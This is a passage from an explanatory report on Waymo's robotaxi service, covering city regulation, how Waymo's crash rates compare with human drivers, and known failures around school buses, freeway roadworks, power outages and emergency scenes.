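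Some cities would probably refuse the service if they had the power. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) reported in March that city leaders in Boston and Seattle were proposing to ban autonomous vehicles. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), opposed even that statewide bill as too rigid. The foundation wants rules that set a performance standard and let companies decide how to meet it. That approach would be hard to maintain if hundreds of cities could add their own requirements.

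The San Diego council's phrase "if and how" combines two powers. The patchwork argument is strongest against letting cities decide "if" the cars can operate, especially against having each city judge the driving software for itself. Few cities have the engineers to do that, and crossing a city boundary doesn't make the software less safe.

The argument against local control is much weaker when cities want to regulate how driverless cars operate, rather than whether they can. Cities already decide where trucks can go, where buses have priority and where cars can stop. Waymo can keep its cars off a street by marking it as closed on its map, so it could presumably comply with a rule that kept them away from a busy trolley crossing. Such rules would inconvenience Waymo but wouldn't stop it from serving a region.

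California's Senate Bill 915, introduced by Senator Dave Cortese, would have let cities issue their own permits for autonomous car services, according to KTVU Fox 2's *California 'Waymo' bill aims to give cities more authority*. A California State Assembly analysis, apparently of the same bill, describes a version that let cities charge for traffic violations but prohibited them from banning safe autonomous cars. Smaller cities could adopt rules only if a neighboring city already had substantially the same ones. This would have prevented much of the variation in rules between cities, but the bill did not become law.

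A city could still set conditions so strict that they amounted to a ban. A state could prevent this by limiting cities to rules about specific streets, stopping places and emergencies, and by letting companies appeal. It could also require cities to justify their rules on grounds of safety or traffic, so that they could not keep robotaxis out simply to protect taxis from competition. A state that wants to help taxi drivers can do so directly, without denying the service to everyone else.

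Waymo argued in 2023 that cities could already deal with disruptions through traffic enforcement. Enforcement works for a car parked illegally, but it works poorly for a recurring problem. Officers can act only after something has happened, and each ticket concerns one car, while the cause may be software the whole fleet shares. California had no way to cite a company for a driverless car's moving violations until July 2026, when police gained the power to send the company a notice.

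Cities would also need better information to write sensible rules. San Francisco complained in 2023 that Waymo's public data was so heavily redacted that the city couldn't tell whether the company had few reported incidents because its cars drove well or because they drove fewer miles. The Los Angeles transportation department asked for data in a common format for managing its streets. A state could require companies to provide such data without giving any city a veto, and MTS could then check how often Waymos block its trolleys.

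## How safe are the cars, and does the evidence cover these cities?

Waymo's cars have had about a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers in the five areas where Waymo has driven enough to compare: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo has not yet published a crash rate for San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa.

### Waymo's figures for five other areas

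On September 24, Waymo (2026) announced results from more than 270 million fully autonomous miles (271.3 million through June 2026, according to its safety page). Phoenix and the Bay Area account for nearly two-thirds of those miles, and Atlanta for 3 percent. The table compares Waymo with the human benchmark, the estimated rate at which human drivers crash on comparable roads.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Estimated crashes avoided |
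|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 55 |

By these numbers, Waymos were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 that would be expected for human drivers over the same distance. For crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymos had about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The 95 percent reduction is imprecise because there were so few of these crashes, and three more would have lowered it to about 90 percent.

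The estimate of 841 avoided crashes assumes that people would otherwise have driven all of those miles. But a robotaxi also drives empty on its way to the next passenger, and someone using their own car wouldn't have driven those miles. If a Waymo drives two miles for each human mile it replaces, injury crashes fall by 64 percent instead of 82.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the type of crash:

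| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, probably because a careful car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

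The seven pedestrian crashes presumably include one in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, when an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old crossing a street in a school zone. The child had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board described the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), and NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation covering about 3,067 vehicles with the fifth-generation system.

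Waymo's overall safety results have been steady. Through December 2025, it reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 92 percent fewer serious ones. Its total mileage has since grown by more than half.

### How does Waymo make the comparison?

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA under a 2021 federal order. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report, about a crash in Las Vegas in July 2026. A Waymo was slowing for a stop sign when an SUV approaching from behind hit its rear corner, ran into a utility pole and then rolled back into the Waymo. The SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries. Waymo wrote the account, and the public version has the exact date and street names blacked out.

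For human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive. It then makes several adjustments.

The first correction is for crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's advantage would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction.

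Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is three. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures don't include it.

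When two human drivers collide, the benchmark counts two crashed vehicles, because each driver has been in a crash. Likewise, a Waymo that hits another company's car counts as one crashed vehicle. Police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles nationally in 2022. Comparing Waymo's rate with the number of crashes, rather than vehicles, would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

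Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeway driving, for both its own cars and human drivers, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles. This suits San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where the service started without freeway trips, but it also means the statistics can't show whether Waymo's freeway driving was safe before the company stopped it in November.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, both for its own cars and for human drivers. It says that fault is a legal question. Counting every crash also makes statistical sense, because a car that often braked for no reason might cause many rear-end crashes that were blamed on the driver behind, and those crashes would otherwise be left out.

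The comparison omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a cyclist swerved to avoid a Waymo and fell, the injury wouldn't count. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the omission isn't obviously unfair.

Outsiders have had less information about minor crashes since June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report some crashes with $1,000 or less of damage. Companies must still report such a crash if their car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Because of this change, Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its total number of crashes with the human total. The change shouldn't affect the injury figures, since companies must still report crashes that cause injuries.

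### Earlier studies by Waymo and its partners

Waymo's first peer-reviewed comparison of this kind (Kusano et al., 2024) covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the researchers extended the work to 56.7 million miles a year later and found the largest reduction at intersections.

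Liability insurance claims reflect fault more closely than crash reports do, because victims can claim against the insurance of a driver who injures them or damages their property. A study of 3.8 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 76 percent fewer property claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims.

A second study covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Jang (2026) notes in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that Waymo had only nine property claims and two injury claims. The second study also compared Waymo with people driving newer cars, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, so its advantage doesn't come mainly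 from being compared with older cars.

### What did independent researchers find?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research group funded by US car insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, is the best independent check on Waymo's figures, but it covers only 2021 to 2024.

The three researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving autonomous vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, setting aside damage to expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Of these crashes, 64 involved fully autonomous Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles.

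Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than human drivers', almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

Judging which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but only a large error would erase the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo reported 372 fully autonomous crashes in that period. To match the human rate, about 203 of them would have to be serious enough for a reasonable person to report, more than three times as many as the researchers counted.

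The evidence for rare crash types is much weaker. Waymo's rate of rear-ending other cars was 91 percent lower than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher, based on three. These counts are too small to be a good guide to the risks in San Diego, including for cyclists.

The study isn't fully independent of Waymo either. It relies on the company's mileage figures and crash descriptions, and Teoh and Kidd had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. Those are reasons for caution, but no other source has comparable information.

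### Why do the San Francisco results differ so much?

IIHS found that Waymo had 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was about 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, though this was based on only two Waymo crashes in about half a million miles.

Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistent police reporting. That is plausible because Waymo's release notes also describe widespread underreporting of minor crashes in California. Unreported crashes by human drivers would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. The IIHS figures show a 76 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco.

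The two groups also measure human driving over different areas. The table's last column excludes the correction for unreported crashes so that Waymo's benchmark is more comparable with the IIHS rate.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
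| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The two sets of figures agree almost exactly for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's figure for San Francisco is more than three times as high as IIHS's. IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, many of which are in the dense city center.

Waymo's approach is more sensible for a taxi service, but its 90 percent reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment. Compared with the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's current injury rate there would still be 64 percent lower.

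### Could the cars look safer than they are?

About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, which made those collisions less likely to count as injury crashes. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference between autonomous and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. That estimate doesn't apply to Waymo's 82 percent figure, which is based on injury crashes per mile.

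The IIHS data allow a rough correction for empty cars. People were hurt, or may have been, in 15 of the 33 crashes when the Waymo had passengers and in 6 of the 31 when it was empty. If the share had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Raising Waymo's current injury rate by the same proportion gives 0.93 per million miles, still 75 percent below the human benchmark.

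Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 percent. This is a strong argument. Empty cars make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't account for most of the reduction.

The crash reports may favor the companies that write them. Jang used an AI model to identify which vehicle hit the other from the reports' written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the autonomous car hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. IIHS also used the written descriptions to identify which vehicle hit the other, so it may have missed some crashes in which a Waymo hit another car.

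The cars still did well when Jang used the points of contact instead. In the more severe rear-end crashes, an autonomous car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hit it from behind. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often. These figures cover several companies' cars, mostly Waymos.

Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports the criticism that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads. They may also use slower roads than most people do. In the IIHS data, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so it's hard to know how much slower roads help Waymo in the safety comparison. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for people. If that reflects more driving at night, when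 crash rates are higher, the comparison somewhat understates Waymo's safety.

Streetsblog USA argues that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo says the average is the right comparison for measuring how its service affects safety on today's roads. That is true for a city as a whole, but a sober, attentive driver deciding whether to take a Waymo needs a different comparison. If such drivers had injury crashes at half the average rate, they would have about 1.9 per million miles, nearly three times Waymo's rate. The halving is an assumption, since nobody has the mileage data to check it.

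IIHS president David Harkey considered the evidence good "on a limited scale" but warned that the federal data weren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo publishes its mileage by choice, and if it stopped, outside researchers could no longer calculate its crash rate.

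### How many miles would a new city need?

At the average rates for the five areas, human drivers would have about four injury crashes in a million miles, and Waymo would have about one or slightly less. A million miles isn't enough to tell the two rates apart reliably, because crash counts vary partly by chance.

If crashes happen independently at the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, the chance of no crashes in the first million miles is about 2 percent, and the chance of exactly one is about 9 percent. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have at most one crash about 11 percent of the time. Over the first two million miles, the chance of at most one crash is below 1 percent.

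The answer also depends on how dangerous the city is:

| Human injury-crash rate | Chance of one or none in 1 million miles | Chance of one or none in 2 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| As in Phoenix (1.95) | 42% | 10% |
| Five-area average (3.77) | 11% | 0.5% |
| As in San Francisco (6.71) | 1% | Almost zero |

If people in Tampa crash as rarely as those in Phoenix, a low crash count after a million miles would be very weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there. Four million miles would be a reasonable minimum, because cars that crashed at the human rate would have only a 0.4 percent chance of having one crash or none over that distance.

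Waymo could also have more crashes than usual in a new city by chance. At its usual rate, it would have two or more injury crashes in its first million miles in a city about 15 percent of the time. Two such crashes in San Diego would therefore be weak evidence that the cars drive worse there.

Waymo has probably not yet driven a million miles of public service in any of the three cities. Its fleet of about 4,000 cars drives around 4 million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles per car. At that rate, with 36 to 50 cars in each city, Waymo would have driven about 490,000 to 680,000 miles each in San Diego and Tampa by early December. In San Antonio, it would have driven about 690,000 to 960,000, excluding the months without service. These totals could be higher if Waymo has added cars since the launches.

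Even half a million miles without an injury crash would be weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, because a fleet that crashed at the average human rate would have about a 15 percent chance of the same record.

### What about deaths?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes far more miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. A fleet would have to drive roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash before the chance of that happening at the human rate fell below 5 percent.

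A city where Waymo drives 50,000 miles a week would take 52 years to reach that total. Even if Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, the city would have only about one every 17 years. A few years without a death in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa would therefore be almost no evidence that the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

Fully autonomous Waymos have been involved in at least three fatal crashes:

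| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | San Francisco | A speeding vehicle hit another, which then struck a stopped Waymo from behind |
| September 14, 2025 | Tempe, Arizona | A motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and fled |
| August 7, 2026 | Dallas | A car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane |

All three Waymos were empty. NBC Bay Area reported that the San Francisco crash killed one person and injured seven, and in a separate report called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, but it had a safety driver at the wheel.

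Waymo told a local station that its car in the 2025 Tempe crash was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Boing Boing (2025). In the Dallas crash, a man died after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo (CBS News, 2026). The Waymo had slowed down, according to Alvarez (2026). In each account, another driver or rider started the crash. Some of the details come from Waymo, but there is no sign that its car was mainly to blame in any of the crashes.

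The first two deaths happened in areas and months that Waymo's safety page covers. At the human rate, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes there by June 2026. If that rate applied to Waymo, there would be about a 6 percent chance of two or fewer, so the record is encouraging but just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The calculation is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and somewhat different areas. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

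Severe crashes still happen around Waymo's cars. On November 16, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into a second one, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Three people went to the hospital, including one with life-threatening injuries who was reportedly the speeding driver.

### Do the results carry over to the three cities?

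The best reason to expect similar results is that Waymo's injury rate has varied much less from place to place than the human rate:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |

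If a new city had Waymo's highest injury-crash rate, from Los Angeles, and the lowest human rate, from Phoenix, Waymo would still have 56 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its injury-crash rate would have to be more than twice its Los Angeles rate to erase that advantage.

Atlanta is a useful test because Waymo added it to the comparison only this year. In June, Waymo (2026) reported a statistically significant 86 percent reduction in injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in the city. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's post that consistent results across locations helped support the conclusions. At 50,000 miles a week, Waymo would need about two years to drive that far in one of the new cities.

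Teoh and colleagues were more cautious, saying their results might not apply to places Waymo enters later. Waymo also chooses its cities and the streets it serves within them, so success in five cities doesn't guarantee success in a sixth. The evidence fits some cities better than others.

Waymo's safety record probably applies best to San Diego's roads and weather, which resemble those of Los Angeles. But service in San Diego started with the Ojai, and most of the recorded miles come from older cars. Waymo's published results combine all its vehicles and software versions. The company says, correctly, that splitting them up would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, but it could still publish the miles and crashes for each generation.

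Waymo started service in San Antonio with the Jaguar I-PACE, and the city is only about 80 miles from Austin. The main doubt about whether the safety evidence applies there is flooding, which injury statistics barely measure. For example, an empty car driving into a creek doesn't count as an injury crash.

The evidence fits Tampa least well. None of the five areas is in Florida, Waymo started in Tampa with the newer Ojai, and the city's summers are very wet. Only 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. That is too few to show how the cars perform in rain, especially without knowing how many miles they drove in it.

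In the insurance-pricing study, Jang tried to predict Waymo's crash rate in new cities from its record in four others and from how similar the cities were in roads, population and human crash history. The model's 95 percent range was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami.

The middle estimates, around one crash per million miles or less, are hard to believe because they cover all crashes reported to NHTSA, including minor ones, and Waymo's actual rate was at least 2.9 per million miles in each of the four cities Jang studied. The width of the ranges is more informative because it reflects how uncertain the predictions are. Four cities are too few to show reliably which differences between cities matter, and Jang estimates that it would take about twelve to test the method properly.

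### Have there been crashes in the three cities?

Waymo reported at least one crash in San Antonio between June 2025 and April 2026. Jang's pricing study mentions a small number of crashes there but excludes them from its analysis and gives no count or details. They could include crashes with a specialist at the wheel or the incidents in which cars were caught in floodwater, so they can't be used to estimate how often Waymo's robotaxis injure people in the city.

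That study ended before public rides began in San Diego and Tampa. Jang's later study uses federal reports through August 2026, which would include any reported crashes during testing in those cities, but it doesn't break them down by city. Neither study covers the public service in San Diego or Tampa, so neither can show whether it has had crashes.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so outsiders can eventually count them for each city, but they will also need Waymo's local mileage to calculate a rate. According to its release notes, Waymo published its Atlanta mileage in June 2025, long before it had driven enough miles there to compare its cars with human drivers. It could do the same for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa now.

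## What goes wrong around emergency crews, school buses and roadworks?

A car can block an ambulance or drive past a stopped school bus without hitting anything, and Waymo's crash rates don't include such incidents. Waymo has repeatedly had problems like these, mostly in cities where it has operated longer than in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa.

| Failure | Waymo's remedy | What happened next |
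|---|---|---|
| Cars moved off while a school bus's lights still flashed (fall 2025) | Software update, finished November 17, 2025 | More violations in Austin |
| Cars stalled at dark traffic signals (December 20, 2025) | Software update | No published results |
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes (April and May 2026) | Software update, finished June 29, 2026 | Three cars entered a closure on November 5 |
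| Cars got in the way of emergency crews (2026) | Not public | The federal regulator called for solutions in July |

### School buses

Drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In the fall of 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on too early. Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and continued while the stop arm was still out.

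Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On August 20 Waymo released software that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the update.

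Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while looking into a rise in cars passing school buses. They sent out a fix between November 5 and 17, ahead of the normal release schedule. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on December 2, two weeks after every affected car had the fix. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all with the 5th generation of the Waymo Driver. Waymo knew of no collisions, but it linked the fault to 12 police citations between September 25 and November 14. The last citation came while Waymo was rolling out the fix, so that car may not have had the new software yet.

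Austin's school district recorded more violations after the update. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own in January 2026, according to a TechCrunch article that lawyers later attached to a complaint before the CPUC (2026).

The safety board found that at least one of the later cases had a different cause. In January, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Waymo's fix could not have prevented this, because it only changed what a car does once it has identified the bus as loading.

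Many people also pass school buses illegally, so it is hard to say how Waymo compares with human drivers. The Safety Board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall, but Waymo's report gives neither those rates nor its own. A useful comparison would need the number of stopped buses Waymo's cars met, as well as the number they passed.

Public service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa began after the recall, so San Antonio's Jaguars should have had the fix from the start. The recall didn't cover the 6th-generation system used in San Diego and Tampa, and Waymo hasn't published any results on how that system performs around school buses.

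### Freeway roadworks

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more Waymos made the same kind of mistake on April 19. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

Despite the improvement, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones and into lanes where construction was under way on May 18. Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day.

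Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that the May failures happened either because the software did not recognize the construction zone or because it put too much weight on avoiding another freeway hazard. In the second case, for example, a car trying to keep its distance from a swerving truck might treat a coned-off lane as free space, even if it had detected every cone.

The Safety Board decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars, again all with the 5th-generation system. NHTSA's June 17 acknowledgment, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), still listed the remedy as under development, but Waymo had begun installing it the day before. Waymo resumed freeway driving from June 25, and the last cars got the update on June 29.

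The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and less likely to enter one to avoid another hazard. It also made them slow down when they might already be in one. This last change could matter most to road workers, since a car going 65 mph needs about 470 feet to stop with moderate braking. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

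The next publicly known failure came 19 weeks after the remedy. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, Potter reported.

The next day, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo reached the stopped cars and looked for a way around them. It edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car then returned to the line.

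California's motor vehicle department responded with the freeway ban. A department spokesperson said the new incidents had happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The state therefore treated the June remedy as inadequate. Paoletto reported that Waymo said it had paused freeway driving in other states to "evaluate our performance".

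Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing collided on US 101. The claim that the incidents were largely isolated is weak. Five cars made the same kind of mistake in one day in April, seven did in May, and three entered the same closure in November. Cars that share software are likely to share its errors, so if one Waymo mishandles a closure, the next one to arrive may do the same.

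The update could still have helped. Waymos may have passed thousands of construction zones correctly between June and November, but without a count, nobody outside the company can tell how much the failure rate changed. The rate needs to be very low to keep crews on foot safe, and Waymo has not shown that it is.

The recall dealt only with freeways. The three October cities have no freeway rides, but their streets have roadworks, and Waymo hasn't said whether the same update improved its driving around cones on ordinary streets.

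### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco and left traffic signals dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Waymo said the cars got through 7,000 dark signals successfully, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

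At a dark signal, a car will occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm that its plan is safe. This extra precaution works well when one signal fails, but during the power cut, cars all over the city sent requests at once, faster than staff could answer them. The waiting cars blocked traffic.

Even a small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose 70 people are on duty, as in February 2026, and each answer takes 15 seconds. They can answer 280 questions a minute. If 300 come in every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait more than two minutes for an answer. The request rate and answer time are illustrative, since Waymo hasn't published either.

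Nearly 1,600 Waymos stopped for at least two minutes, and people had to move more than 60 of them by hand, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites TechCrunch. The larger figure may count stops rather than separate cars, since Waymo had only about 3,000 fully autonomous cars nationwide that fall and half of them were unlikely to be in San Francisco.

A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's line for emergency crews spent 53 minutes on hold. This may be the most worrying detail, because the event that stranded the cars also made it harder for the city to get them moved. At a hearing in March, Supervisor Alan Wong complained that first responders "should not be AAA roadside assistance". Since July, a California law known as AB 1777 has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

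Waymo promised a fleet-wide software update that would give its cars information about power outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The cars should then ask for confirmation less often, but the change also removes a check that Waymo once thought worth having. The company hasn't published figures on how often the updated cars ask for confirmation or how safely they cross without it.

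San Francisco had another mass stoppage on July 4, 2026. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One Waymo drove over a lit firework with passengers inside, but nobody was hurt. Crowds caused this jam rather than dark signals, so it provides little evidence about the December update, but it does show that Waymo had not solved the wider problem of many cars getting stuck in one place.

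Power cuts are probably a bigger concern in Tampa than in the other two October cities, because of its hurricanes and summer storms. A fleet of a few dozen cars can't block a city the way San Francisco's fleet did. But if the cars in Tampa share remote staff with larger cities, a blackout in Los Angeles could leave them waiting for answers too.

### Ambulances, fire engines and police

Axios (2026) reported that earlier that year, a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo blocked the road as emergency crews responded. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) includes body camera video showing that a deputy constable had to drive the car away himself.

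Emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin complained to NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymos sometimes froze during incidents, blocked stations and ignored hand signals, according to the news aggregator AI Directory.

An outside evaluation in December 2024 was much more favorable. Hawkins (2024) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* that it found Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to a traffic officer's hand signals. Both accounts could be accurate, because a car that can follow hand signals may still fail when smoke, parked fire engines and several people waving make the scene confusing. The evaluation also came before Waymo had expanded to most of its current cities.

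On July 8, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of fully autonomous cars about what its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with first responders. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a term engineers use when nothing has broken but the system can't handle a situation it will meet. He also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", since a company operating in a city should expect to meet fire engines before long.

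In the letter, Morrison wrote that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions. He set no deadline for putting them into effect and no standard for the cars to meet. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* described the letter as a "call to action". News reports made the letter sound stricter than it was. The headline of The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* gave the end of July as the deadline for a fix.

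Morrison named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target. Waymo declined to comment. It is unclear what the company told NHTSA afterward, or whether it has changed how its cars behave at emergency scenes.

NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the problem by mid-July, according to Axios. That makes it harder to follow than the school bus and freeway failures, because private meetings don't produce a public record like a recall report.

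Without one, the cause is partly guesswork. Stopping is usually the safest choice for a car that can't determine what to do, but it can be wrong in front of an ambulance. A simple rule to get out of the way doesn't work either, as the school bus recall showed. The car has to identify who needs the space and find somewhere to go without blocking someone else. If it can't, a person has to move it quickly.

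Since July, emergency officials in California have been able to send a company an electronic boundary around an incident, and its cars then have two minutes to leave or avoid the area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company can have its permit restricted or suspended if its cars don't comply, the state's motor vehicle department said in a statement carried by Sierra Daily News.

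San Diego's emergency officials can use this power even though the city can't license robotaxis. It should work well for a long fire or a police standoff. It helps less in the first few minutes, before anyone has drawn a boundary, and it can't move a car that has frozen. A San Francisco supervisor wanted to go further and fine companies whose cars interfere with emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

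### What has happened in the three cities?

Police and firefighters in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa have said little in public about Waymo, but this is weak evidence that the cars rarely cause them problems. The fleets are small and two of the services are only three months old, so crews may not have met many of the cars yet. Officials in Austin and San Francisco also raised some of their complaints privately.

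In San Antonio, the best-known incident is still the April flood. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the state's new rules, including the required plan for emergency crews, to robotaxis that blocked first responders. The law itself dates from 2025, so the 2026 incidents can't have prompted it.

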